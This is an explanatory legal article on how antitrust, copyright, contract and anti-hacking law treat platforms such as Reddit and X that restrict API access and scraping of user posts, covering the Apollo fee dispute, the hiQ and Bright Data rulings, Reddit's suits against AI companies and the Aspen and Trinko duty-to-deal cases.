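# Antitrust law and platform restrictions on access to user-generated data

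## What do platforms restrict, and what does antitrust law ask?

Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, limits what firms with market power may do to rivals, suppliers and customers. Lawyers and economists disagree about how far it limits large online platforms' control over user-generated data, meaning the posts, profiles, ratings, contact lists and similar information that people contribute when they use a service such as Facebook, LinkedIn, Reddit or X. The platform decides who else gets this data and at what price. A developer may want it to build a better app for reading posts, a search company to index them, a university to study them, or an AI company to train a model on them. Data is not mentioned in either the main American statute, which Congress passed in 1890, or the European rule, which dates to the Treaty of Rome of 1957.

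### APIs and scraping

The authorised route to a platform's data is an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program requests data or functions from another on terms the provider sets. Reddit, for example, is a site where users write and rank posts in more than 100,000 active forums, or subreddits. When someone opens a forum in an app for reading Reddit, the app requests the newest posts from Reddit's servers. The servers identify the app and return the posts as structured text, which the app displays in its own layout. Apps can also send data to Reddit. Zuplo's *Dive Into The Reddit API* (2024), a guide for developers, lists submitting new content and using moderation tools alongside retrieving posts, comments and user profiles.

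Scraping means copying data automatically from web pages, without using the API. The program loads the page a human visitor would see and extracts the relevant text. It needs no key from the platform, but it tends to break when the page layout changes. RSS feeds fall between scraping and API access. Rijo explains in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (2026) that they let software check a page for new items without logging in, which makes them convenient for readers and lets scrapers collect data with little effort.

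The law distinguishes between closing an API and blocking a scraper. The platform supplies the API, so closing it is a refusal to deal, which is a firm's unilateral decision not to supply or cooperate with another firm. A scraper takes data without the platform supplying it, so the platform has to stop it with technical barriers, contract terms or a lawsuit.

### How a platform closes access

Fees are the most visible restriction, and they usually come with rate limits, which cap the number of requests a program may send in a given time. In 2023 Reddit allowed 100 free requests a minute for apps that identify themselves through OAuth, a standard login protocol for software, and 10 a minute for other apps, according to TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained*.

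A platform can also forbid a particular use, whatever its volume. In 2023 Twitter (now X) eliminated third-party apps for reading its posts, according to the economics consultancy Fideres. Those apps competed with Twitter's own. Facebook once had a comparable policy against apps that duplicated its features, and American courts have since ruled on it.

Platforms can also revoke access that a developer already has. GummySearch, a commercial research tool that depended on Reddit's data, told its customers that Reddit's policies required it to become non-commercial by the end of November 2025 or shut down. It stopped selling subscriptions. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* requires developers, moderators and researchers to get explicit approval before they take any data through the API. In August 2026 a Reddit administrator wrote that limited public access would continue. On September 30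 the company announced that this access would end in March 2027, except for partners with written agreements. Rijo reports that everyone else has to rebuild on Devvit, Reddit's own platform for apps, or negotiate a commercial deal.

Login walls restrict both scrapers and ordinary readers. Reddit said in October 2026 that it would move to a primarily logged-in service. Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*, notes that nearly 59% of Reddit's daily visitors in the third quarter were logged out, and that the first tests will run outside the United States. The homepage will stay open to everyone, according to Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*. Login walls also make it easier for a platform to sue for breach of contract, because anyone who opens an account agrees to its terms of service.

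Since November 15, 2024, X's terms have made a user liable for $15,000 for requesting, viewing or accessing more than a million posts within 24 hours in violation of the rules. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, linked the clause to X's failed lawsuit against a non-profit research group that had scraped public posts. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that X kept the charge in its 2026 terms, which bar scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without written consent.

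### What Reddit charged in 2023

A high enough price has the same effect as revoking access. Reddit announced in April 2023 that heavy users of its API, which had been free, would have to pay. At the end of May it told Christian Selig, the sole developer of Apollo, a popular iPhone app for browsing the site, that the rate would be $12,000 for 50 million requests, according to MacRumors' *Popular Reddit App Apollo Would Need to Pay $20 Million Per Year* (2023). Apollo had made 7 billion requests in the previous month. At that volume, the bill would have been $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year. Apollo was averaging roughly 160,000 requests a minute, and the free allowance was 100.

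An average Apollo user generated 344 requests a day, which at Reddit's rate would cost Selig about $2.50 a month, or $30 a year. Apollo's most expensive subscription, at $12.99 a year, would not have covered this, and many people used the app for free or for a single payment of $4.99. Selig closed the app at the end of June. Fideres counts at least five mobile apps that shut down because of the new fees.

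Selig compared Reddit's price with that of Imgur, an image-hosting site that charged Apollo $166 for the same number of calls. Reddit's price was 72 times as high. The comparison is only suggestive, since Imgur may have had its own reasons to price low. Twitter is a comparison at the high end. Its top published tier had been $2,899 a month, but in March 2023 it began quoting a minimum of $42,000 a month for large-scale access, Social Media Today reported. The change affected academics most. They had published more than 17,500 papers using the platform's data since 2020, according to Stokel-Walker's *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* (2023). In an open letter covered in ABC 17 News' *Academic researchers blast Twitter's data paywall as 'outrageously expensive'*, a coalition of researchers objected that the $100 tier allowed only 10,000 tweets a month while the upper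 tiers cost as much as $210,000.

X has since changed its API pricing model again. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, reports that X ended two flat plans, at $200 and $5,000, and still sends commercial users to a separate Enterprise plan. Reading a post now costs half a cent, according to *X (Twitter) API Pricing in 2026* (Czuryszkiewicz, 2026). X caps pay-per-use customers at 3 million post reads a month and charges developers a tenth of a cent per item to fetch their own posts, followers and bookmarks through their own app.

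| Price | Terms | Per 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Imgur, as Apollo paid it in 2023 | $166 for 50 million calls | $0.003 |
| Reddit, 2023 | $12,000 for 50 million requests | $0.24 |
| Twitter, large-scale access, 2023 | $42,000 for 50 million tweets | $0.84 |
| Twitter, basic tier, 2023 | $100 for 10,000 tweets | $10 |
| X, pay-per-use, 2026 | $0.005 per post | $5 |
| X, contract penalty | $15,000 per million posts in a day | $15 |

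Reddit and Imgur charge per request, and one request can return a whole page of posts, while X charges for each post returned. The price gap between Reddit and X is therefore wider than it appears in the table. X's penalty for unauthorised reading is only three times its list price, though a scraper has no lawful way to buy a million posts a day on the pay-per-use plan.

### Reddit's reasons and the objections

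Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, first explained the fees by pointing to AI. Google and OpenAI had said they trained language models on Reddit data, and Huffman said Reddit did not need to give that value to "some of the largest companies in the world for free", as quoted in Gordon's *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data* (2023). By June, management spoke instead of covering costs and becoming a self-sustaining business, according to Fortune's *Reddit revolt puts CEO Steve Huffman in a tough position* (2023). Reddit was preparing to go public at the time.

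Reddit's two reasons for charging support different prices. If it was targeting AI developers, it could have charged by purpose and exempted reading apps, as it did moderation bots and some non-commercial apps for disabled users. A defender could reply that anyone could then pose as a reading app to get free access. If the reason was cost, the charges can be compared with Reddit's own estimate. Huffman put the "pure infrastructure costs" of supporting the third-party apps at about $10 million a year, as Grantham-Philips reported in *Reddit CEO defiant as moderator strike shutters thousands of forums* (2023), but Apollo alone would have owed twice that.

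Part of the difference seems to be lost business. Gordon reported that one developer had told other users that Reddit's staff cited "the opportunity costs of users not using the official app". Selig published part of a call as *Reddit call transcript*. In it, the two sides discussed Apollo's opportunity cost, and Reddit's representative agreed that Apollo had used the API free for many years without breaking any rules. Huffman disputed the $20 million estimate and maintained that Reddit had banned nobody and that developers only had to cover their costs.

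Moderators, who are volunteers, had a different complaint. Many preferred outside apps because they were faster and had more features than the official one, according to CJR's *Reddit goes to war with its volunteer moderators* (2023). Nearly 9,000 subreddits went dark in protest in June 2023, and more than 4,000 were still dark at the end of the week. In Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023), Cornell University researcher Sarah Gilbert warned that moderators also relied on data archives and that the official app was inaccessible to people with visual impairments. Tsai's *Reddit to Charge for API* (2023) collects reactions, including a claim that an outside app was about the only efficient way to use Reddit with a screen reader.

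Reddit answered that 93% of moderator actions already took place on its own website and apps, and that most developers would pay nothing. Huffman announced that 90% of apps would stay free, and the figure given in mid-June was 98%. Reddit also promised free access for moderation tools, which are among the software that must now leave the public API by March 2027.

### What a claim must show

A broken promise or a high price does not by itself violate antitrust law. If Selig had sued Reddit under American antitrust law, the two main provisions would have been Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so it requires at least two parties. Section 2 forbids monopolisation, which means acquiring or keeping monopoly power through exclusionary conduct. It also forbids attempts to monopolise that have a dangerous probability of success.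 Section 2 can apply to a firm acting alone, and Reddit set its API fees by itself, so Section 2 is the more natural fit.

A deal between Reddit and a favoured customer could also raise an issue under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Reddit now faces counterclaims under the Act over a $60 million agreement that allegedly left Google as the only search engine able to index the site. The filing alleges that Bing, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Qwant lost access on July 1, 2024 (Rijo, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, 2026).

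The EU counterpart to Section 2 is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Since the 1970s, the EU's Court of Justice has defined dominance as economic strength that lets a firm behave to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. For a dispute about API fees, the biggest difference between the two laws is how they treat price. A lawful monopolist in the United States may charge as much as customers will pay, and a high price raises a Section 2 problem only when it is used to exclude competitors. Article 102 lists unfair prices as an abuse in themselves, though authorities rarely bring such cases.

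Under either system, a plaintiff starts by defining the market, which is the set of products that customers treat as reasonable substitutes. This choice could decide Apollo's case. Reddit is one site among many if the market is online discussion or people's attention, but it controls the whole supply of data if the market is Reddit's data or the apps that display it. Fideres takes the narrower view and describes two linked markets, one in which Reddit supplies the data and one in which its own app competes with its customers' apps. Courts are wary of defining a market as one company's product.

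The next question is whether the platform has power in that market. American courts define monopoly power as the ability to raise prices profitably or to exclude competition. The usual evidence is a large market share, but a large share proves little if customers can easily leave, so plaintiffs suing platforms rely on network effects and switching costs. A network effect exists when a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. If a bicycle repair forum has 50,000 members and a better new forum has 50, a question might get an answer within an hour on the old forum but might never get one on the new forum, so nobody wants to move first. A switching cost is what a user loses by moving to a competitor. A member who has spent ten years writing answers on the old forum would lose an archive and a reputation by leaving.

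Data access affects both. If the newcomer could import old answers, or show posts from both forums side by side, its small membership would matter less. But network effects do not make a platform invulnerable. Fideres itself contrasts Reddit, where the 2023 boycott achieved little, with Twitter, which lost enough users and advertisers after changing owners that rivals such as Meta's Threads gained a foothold.

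Having monopoly power is not in itself unlawful. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court distinguished wilfully acquiring or maintaining that power from growing through a superior product, business acumen or luck. The plaintiff therefore has to identify exclusionary conduct. Courts often follow the order of proof from a federal appeals court's 2001 Microsoft decision. The plaintiff first shows that the conduct harms competition, the defendant offers a legitimate justification, and the plaintiff then rebuts it or shows that the harm outweighs the benefit. Economists would call the theory against Reddit input foreclosure, in which a firm that controls something its competitors need raises their costs until they cannot compete. Reddit would defend the fee as the end of a subsidy. Much would then depend on the opportunity cost. Reddit does lose advertising when people use Apollo,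 but any firm loses business in the same way to a successful competitor. Before weighing any of this, an American court would ask whether Reddit had a duty to deal with Apollo at all, since such a duty exists only in narrow circumstances.

An antitrust plaintiff must show harm to competition, and the closing of one company does not establish it. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), local bowling alley operators complained that Brunswick had bought failing alleys and kept them open, depriving the operators of customers they would have gained had those alleys closed. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the operators had lost money to increased competition. Selig would have needed evidence of harm to users, such as fewer good ways to read Reddit, more advertising, more tracking, or less pressure on Reddit to improve its own app. Fideres argues that all of these harms followed,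 since the outside apps neither showed advertisements nor collected data to the same extent. A sceptic would answer that Reddit remained free to read and still had to compete with every other site for its readers' time.

The final issue is the remedy. Private plaintiffs in the United States can recover three times their losses and ask for an injunction. The European Commission can order a firm to end an abuse and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Damages are little use to a developer who wants to stay in business. An order to restore access would require a price, and the two prices Selig had for comparison, $166 and $12,000, are so far apart that a judge would have wide discretion in setting one.

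### Old conduct and new circumstances

Most platform restrictions on data access resemble practices that antitrust lawyers knew a century ago. Firms have long refused to supply competitors, raised the price of an input that their own subsidiary also uses, signed exclusive contracts with a favoured buyer, and supplied something free until customers depended on it, then charged for it. In 1912 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of railways that controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis and ordered them to admit competing lines on fair terms.

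User-generated data is a less familiar product than a railway bridge, which can carry only so many trains. Any number of programs can hold a copy of the same post, and serving one more request costs very little. This weakens the argument that limited capacity justifies restricting access, although 84 billion requests a year do need servers. An order to share posts and profiles may also expose people who are not parties to the case. AI developers are a new class of buyer and may pay far more for the archive than any reading app could. Reddit's reasons for requiring logins in 2026 included its advertising business and the scraping of what it calls proprietary data. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, doubts that respect for users' contributions played any part, and notes that Reddit will not pay those users.

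Unlike the railways at St. Louis, which had paid for their bridges, the platform did not make what it sells. The analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by CJR, wrote during the 2023 dispute that "Huffman and team didn't create that data". Reddit's users created it, and unpaid moderators looked after it. Whether those users therefore have any legal say over who may copy their posts is first a question of copyright, contract and privacy law, and only then of antitrust.

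## Who controls what users post?

A person who writes a post owns the copyright in it as soon as it is written, provided it is at least slightly original. Large platforms leave that ownership with the user. Under X's terms, users keep ownership ("you own your Content") but grant X a worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive licence to copy, adapt and distribute their posts and to let others do so. PPC Land reports that Reddit's user agreement also leaves ownership with users and gives the company only a non-exclusive licence.

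An exclusive licensee can sue people who copy the work, but a non-exclusive licensee has only the owner's permission to use it. If a photographer posts a picture on X and a scraper copies it, the photographer can sue for infringement, but X cannot because its license is non-exclusive. No one owns a copyright in likes, user names or very short comments, because copyright does not protect them.

A platform could claim an exclusive licence to its users' posts, as the classified-advertising site Craigslist did for about three weeks in the summer of 2012. A federal judge later let Craigslist sue a scraper for copying the ads posted in that period. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, a May 2024 order, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suggested why X has not done the same. If X owned the posts, it could lose two statutory protections, one against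 most liability for what other people publish and one against liability for users' copyright infringements. Alsup wrote that X "wants it both ways", keeping these protections while controlling who may copy the posts.

Platforms therefore rely on technical barriers, their terms of service and laws that protect computers. The technical barriers are the least controversial. Alsup wrote that the law generally allows X to use CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots), rate limits and similar tools. Most litigation concerns scrapers that get past them.

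### Computer-access law and hiQ

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking statute from the 1980s, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and lets victims sue. In May 2017 LinkedIn invoked it in a letter to hiQ Labs, a small company that scraped public profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. hiQ sued first, and Judge Edward Chen granted a preliminary injunction that barred LinkedIn from blocking hiQ's access to public profiles while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the injunction in 2019 and again in April 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider.

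The Ninth Circuit reasoned that "without authorization" makes sense only where a visitor needs authorization. Anyone with a browser can open a public web page, so a scraper who opens it probably does not violate the CFAA, even after the owner has objected. The result is different when a site requires a password. In 2016 the same court had ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, whose site gathered people's contacts and messages from several social networks in one place. Facebook's users had given Power their logins and their consent, but the court held that Power violated the CFAA by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. The users' permission was not enough to let an outside company into Facebook's computers, even to fetch their own data.

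In its 2022 hiQ opinion, the court also warned that companies like LinkedIn might create "information monopolies that would disserve the public interest" if they could decide on any basis who may collect data that they show to the public but do not own. Scrapers have quoted this warning ever since. The court was weighing the public interest, as it must before granting a preliminary injunction. It did not define a market or make a finding under antitrust law. The CFAA ruling was preliminary too, since hiQ had to raise only serious questions on the merits.

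The opinion left LinkedIn free to try other claims, and its contract claim succeeded. In November 2022 Judge Chen ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors create fake accounts to check profiles. He left for trial whether LinkedIn had waited too long to object. The parties settled the next month. hiQ, which had already stopped doing business, accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. Its antitrust claims against LinkedIn had also failed.

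### Scraping without logging in

hiQ's defeat suggested that a platform could simply sue for breach of its terms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried this against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped datasets, scraping tools, and access to proxy servers that hide where a request comes from. Bright Data had held accounts on both services and had accepted their terms. In January 2024 Judge Chen nevertheless ruled for Bright Data. He read Meta's terms as governing what people do as users of the services, so they did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped anything behind a login. He also rejected the argument that the ban continued to bind Bright Data after it closed its accounts.

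Meta then dropped the case and waived its right to appeal. In *Facebook Drops Anti-Scraping Lawsuit Against Bright Data*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy wrote that this was the first time a company had defeated a contract claim after scraping in purported violation of an online agreement it knew about. He suspected that Meta now cared more about collecting other people's public data for AI than about protecting its own.

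The ruling against Meta depended on the wording of its terms, which a platform can change. X's terms purport to bind anyone who views the site. Four months after Meta's loss, Alsup held that these terms bound Bright Data, whether or not it was logged in, because it knew what they said and kept scraping. He added that they would not bind many ordinary visitors, since California law usually requires conspicuous notice and a clear act of assent.

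A site's terms of use also bind only those who have agreed to them. If a user copies a thread to another site, and a third party that never agreed to the first site's terms collects it there, those terms do not bind the third party. Henderson and Lemley (2024) make this point in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* about the terms that AI companies attach to their models' output, but the principle applies to contracts generally.

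### When copyright law displaces the contract

X won the argument that Bright Data had accepted its terms and still lost the case in May 2024. Alsup divided its complaint into two grievances, one about access to X's servers and the other about the copying and sale of posts. On copying, he held that federal copyright law preempts X's claims, meaning that it displaces the state contract and tort law on which X relied. He gave three reasons:

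- **Users' rights.** Copyright gives the photographer the power to decide who may copy her picture, and she has licensed X to let others share it. X's ban would hand that power to X, which holds only a non-exclusive licence.
- **Fair use.** Copyright law lets anyone make fair use of a work, for example by quoting it in a review, without permission or payment. Under X's terms the reviewer would need both.
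- **The public domain.** Congress left likes, user names and other unoriginal material free to copy, and X's terms would take them out of circulation.

Alsup wrote that X was in effect building a "private copyright system" to rival the one Congress enacted. He said a platform might still sue to protect its users' privacy, which is not a concern of copyright law. X could not use this exception because it had complained that scraping interfered with its own sales of the data.

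One objection is that a copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only the people who agree to it. The appeals court in Chicago relied on this distinction in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), when it enforced a licence against a man who had copied a telephone directory from a CD-ROM. Alsup answered that X had imposed standard terms on hundreds of millions of people, which comes close to binding everyone, rather than striking a bargain with one sophisticated customer. In 2022, the appeals court in New York went further than *ProCD* allows when it threw out a contract claim against Google by Genius, a song-lyrics site that did not own the lyrics its users had transcribed. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, so the outcome may depend on where the platform sues.

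The law firm Davis Polk advised in *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use* that any contract term limiting the use of data that a company neither owns nor exclusively licenses appears to be at risk. That is a fair reading of Alsup's logic, but one district judge's order does not bind other judges, and at least one judge in the same district has since taken a different approach.

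### Server costs and disguises

X's claims against Bright Data over access failed in May 2024 because X had not alleged enough facts to support them. One claim was trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with movable property. California's Supreme Court held in 2003 that sending unwanted messages through a company's computers is not trespass unless it harms the computers or deprives the owner of their use. X alleged neither. When Judge Alsup asked whether X could say that Bright Data was intruding, X's lawyer replied, "we can't". Alsup also observed that a scraper can burden a server less than a browser does, since it may fetch one item where a browser fetches dozens.

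X then alleged that it had bought 10% to 20% more server capacity to cope with traffic jumps caused by scrapers. According to McCarthy, in *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*, that was enough for Alsup, who on November 26, 2024 let X add the trespass claim along with contract and interference claims based on access, but still excluded the claims based on copying. He also allowed a claim that Bright Data deceives X. X limits requests by internet address, so a company that wants a million pages has to look like many different visitors.

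Alsup also rejected X's claim that Bright Data's conduct was "unfair" under California's business code, because he thought X was simply trying to eliminate competition. Bright Data filed antitrust counterclaims three weeks later.

X also added CFAA and digital copyright claims to the case. Bright Data had not opposed adding them, so Alsup did not examine their merits. The November order let X try to prove its allegations but did not find any of them true. In May, X's main difficulty had been proving damage. If a court enforced X's $15,000 contract penalty, X would no longer have to prove its losses from the scraping.

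### Reddit against Anthropic

Reddit has used different laws against different defendants. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in a California state court. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had scraped posts to train Claude while the company publicly claimed to honour robots.txt, a file that tells bots which pages of a website to avoid. Reddit's five claims, none of them for copyright infringement, are breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass, interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, the intellectual property lawyer Vivek Jayaram said, "State law gives them more levers to protect their data".

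Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was in substance a copyright dispute. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court in March 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), she found that Reddit's content falls within the subject matter of copyright, but that each claim includes an element that a copyright claim lacks, such as limits on methods of access, the bypassing of technical safeguards or promises to protect users' privacy.

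Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that Thompson's order decides only which court will hear the case and rests on allegations Anthropic has not yet had to answer. Its statement that Anthropic is bound by Reddit's user agreement is therefore not a ruling on the merits. The order also does not formally contradict Alsup's decision. Thompson asked whether Reddit's claims are equivalent to copyright claims, while Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, and a claim can pass the first test but fail the second.

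The state court now has to decide whether copyright law defeats the claims. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on August 12, 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reported that the judge appeared receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but gave no indication of how he would rule. Alsup left open an exception for privacy, which gives Reddit a better case than X had. The argument is somewhat awkward for Reddit, though, because it licenses the same posts to Google and OpenAI.

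### Reddit against Perplexity and SerpApi

Reddit's second suit, filed in New York in October 2025, relies on federal copyright law. The defendants include Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and SerpApi, which sells automated access to Google's search results. Reddit alleges that they copied its posts from Google's results pages and evaded SearchGuard, the system Google uses to keep bots out. Reddit also alleges that Perplexity's citations to Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

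The suit rests on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. Anyone injured by this can sue, so a platform can bring a claim without owning the posts. The statute allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act, which could add up to a very large sum for an automated scraper.

At the end of July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the DMCA claims proceed. The defendants had argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages that any human can read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that he compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house only to its residents. The analogy seems strained, since Google's results pages are open to every human, but if it holds, platforms will have a way to protect public pages that hiQ had put beyond the CFAA. Engelmayer also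 held that copyright law displaces Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims. Four months earlier, Thompson had let claims with the same names proceed under California law.

Google brought its own DMCA suit against SerpApi in California and has lost twice. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in July that Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the copyright owners of material in Google's search results. On November 9 she dismissed the rest of the suit, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Engelmayer distinguished the July ruling because Reddit had cited specific terms in its agreement with Google that required protection against unauthorised access. Reddit's dealings with Google, now challenged in antitrust counterclaims, thus helped Reddit sue companies that scrape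 Google.

Mike Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, considers Reddit's suit misconceived because the users hold the copyright and SerpApi was scraping Google. The DMCA claim also requires circumvention of a real barrier, and in December 2025 another New York judge, Sidney Stein, held in a case against OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention (Barry Sookman, 2025). Reddit's case was still going in mid-November 2026, when Perplexity stopped trying to use a law firm that had once represented Reddit.

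### Why copying matters to an antitrust claim

These cases affect how much market power a platform has. If anyone may lawfully copy public posts, a platform's price for them cannot rise far above the cost of scraping. A developer who can collect a post for a hundredth of a cent will not pay X half a cent for it. A platform sued for monopolisation can also argue that rivals can scrape the posts instead of buying them. That argument is hard to reconcile with a lawsuit to stop scraping, and a plaintiff would point out the inconsistency.

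Scraping may suit an AI company that wants old threads in bulk, but it is a poor substitute for some other buyers. An app such as Apollo needed Reddit's cooperation because it also had to let people post, vote and read their private messages. A right to copy public pages also doesn't oblige anyone to keep them public. Reddit plans to put most of its site behind a login, which would place those posts under the ruling against Power Ventures rather than the one in favor of hiQ.

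Scrapers are also at a disadvantage in court because, as McCarthy observes, a platform usually needs only one successful claim to get an injunction. hiQ won on computer access but lost on contract. Bright Data defeated X's claims over copying but still had to defend claims about X's servers. McCarthy thinks an antitrust win at trial might change this. A court could then order the platform to stop blocking the scraper, rather than just reject the platform's claims, but only if antitrust law requires the platform to deal with a company it would rather keep out.

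## When does US law forbid a refusal or a condition?

American antitrust law rarely requires a company, even a monopolist, to deal with its competitors. The Supreme Court stated the modern rule in a 2004 case about telephone networks. Congress had required Verizon, the established local phone company in New York, to let competitors use parts of its network, including the computer systems that processed their customers' orders. Competitors complained that Verizon was neglecting their orders, and regulators penalised it. A law firm that bought its phone service from AT&T, one of those competitors, then sued Verizon for monopolisation.

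In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court that the Sherman Act did not oblige Verizon to help its rivals, even though Verizon may have broken the telecommunications statute. A firm acting alone may generally choose its trading partners, even if it has monopoly power.

### Why courts protect refusals

The most familiar argument against forced sharing is that it discourages investment. A company has less reason to build something it expects to have to share, and its competitors have less reason to build their own if they can demand access to it. This argument is weaker for an archive of posts that users wrote, although a platform would reply that it spent years paying for the site that attracted those users.

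Judges also doubt their own ability to set terms. An order to deal needs a price, and someone has to supervise the order as costs and technology change. A judge with only Reddit's and Imgur's prices to compare would have had little basis for setting a price.

The remaining worry is collusion, which Scalia called "the supreme evil of antitrust" (quoted in Truth on the Market's *Justice Scalia, Monopolization, and Economic Efficiency*, 2016). Competitors who have to negotiate prices and quantities with each other may end up agreeing to charge their customers more.

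Most courts have not confined *Trinko* to outright refusals in industries where a statute already requires sharing, although the law professor Andrew Gavil argues in ProMarket that they could have. Scalia reasoned partly that an antitrust suit would add little because regulators had already punished Verizon, but no American agency sets the terms of access to Reddit or X. Erik Hovenkamp wrote in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* in 2022 that no plaintiff had won a refusal-to-deal case since *Trinko*.

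A firm with no antitrust duty to deal with a rival may also charge that rival a high price. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), small internet providers leased lines from AT&T and competed with it for the same households. They complained that AT&T charged them so much for the lines, and its own customers so little for internet service, that they could not make a profit. The Supreme Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to lease them the lines, so it had no duty to set a price that left them a margin. Apollo was in a similar position, since it would have had to pay Reddit's fees while competing with Reddit's free app. Selig could not have won on that ground alone unless Reddit had a duty to deal with him.

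### The Aspen ski ticket

The main exception comes from a case about Aspen, Colorado, which has four downhill ski mountains. By 1967 the Aspen Skiing Company (Ski Co.) owned three of them, and a smaller company, Aspen Highlands, owned the fourth. In almost every season since 1962, the owners had sold a joint six-day ticket valid on all the mountains and divided the revenue according to how many skiers used each one. Highlands received between 13.2% and 18.5% of the revenue in the four seasons from 1973.

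For the 1977–78 season, Ski Co. insisted on a fixed share, and Highlands accepted 15%. The next year Ski Co. offered 12.5%. One of its directors later told Highlands that he had advocated "an offer that [it] could not accept". Highlands refused, and the joint ticket ended.

Highlands then tried to create its own package by buying Ski Co.'s daily tickets at the full retail price. Ski Co. refused to sell them, and one of its officials explained, "we will not support our competition". It also turned away skiers carrying Highlands' vouchers, although a bank deposit guaranteed the vouchers' full value. Highlands' share of skiing in Aspen fell from 20.5% in 1976–77 to 11% four years later. A jury found that Ski Co. had monopolised the market and awarded $2.5 million in damages, which the court tripled.

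The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Ski Co. in *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). Justice John Paul Stevens examined how the end of the joint four-mountain ticket had affected skiers, Highlands and Ski Co. itself. Skiers had preferred that ticket, which outsold Ski Co.'s three-mountain ticket nearly two to one when both were on sale. Ski Co. had also turned away paying customers by refusing Highlands' vouchers. Accepting them would have cost it nothing and brought in money immediately.

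Ski Co.'s justifications were weak. It objected that nobody could properly monitor who skied where, yet it counted skiers on its own three mountains to divide revenue among those mountains. It also took part in joint ticket programs at other resorts where it faced real competition. Stevens concluded that the jury could reasonably infer that Ski Co. had sacrificed short-run benefits to weaken a smaller rival over the long run.

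The same dispute gives some support to the worry about collusion. In 1975 Colorado's attorney general had sued both companies, alleging that they used their negotiations over the ticket to fix prices. They settled in 1977 and kept the ticket on condition that each set its own prices before negotiating. Within four years of the attorney general's suit, Ski Co. was also sued for refusing to cooperate with Highlands.

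In *Trinko*, Scalia placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2 and distinguished it on its facts. Ski Co. had cooperated voluntarily for years, while Verizon had shared its network only because a statute required it to. Ski Co. refused to sell to Highlands even at its own retail price, which suggested that it expected to charge more once Highlands was weaker. Verizon had only resisted selling at a low price set by regulators. Ski Co. also withheld a product that it sold to everyone else, whereas Verizon did not sell pieces of its network to the public.

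X sells access to posts at a published price. If it refused to sell to a competitor who offered that price, its conduct would resemble Ski Co.'s more than Verizon's. *Aspen* would be harder to apply to a platform that sells data only through private contracts, because a court would have no retail price to compare with the competitor's offer.

### Microsoft's withdrawn APIs

One of the leading decisions applying *Aspen* is about APIs. In June 1994 Microsoft gave outside software companies a test version of its Windows 95 operating system and told them how to use its APIs. Some of these APIs let a program display and open files stored elsewhere on the computer. Novell wanted them for WordPerfect, the main rival to Microsoft Word. In October Microsoft told the companies to stop relying on those APIs. Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, wrote in an email that holding them back would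 give its Office software "a real advantage". Novell had to write its own code, and its programs reached Windows 95 users nine months after the operating system did.

The appeals court in Denver ruled for Microsoft in *Novell v. Microsoft Corporation*. Neil Gorsuch (2013), then a judge on that court, held that a plaintiff who relies on *Aspen* must prove at least that the monopolist ended a voluntary and presumably profitable course of dealing with its rival, and that it gave up short-term profit in a way that was "irrational but for its anticompetitive effect". Lawyers call the second requirement the profit-sacrifice test.

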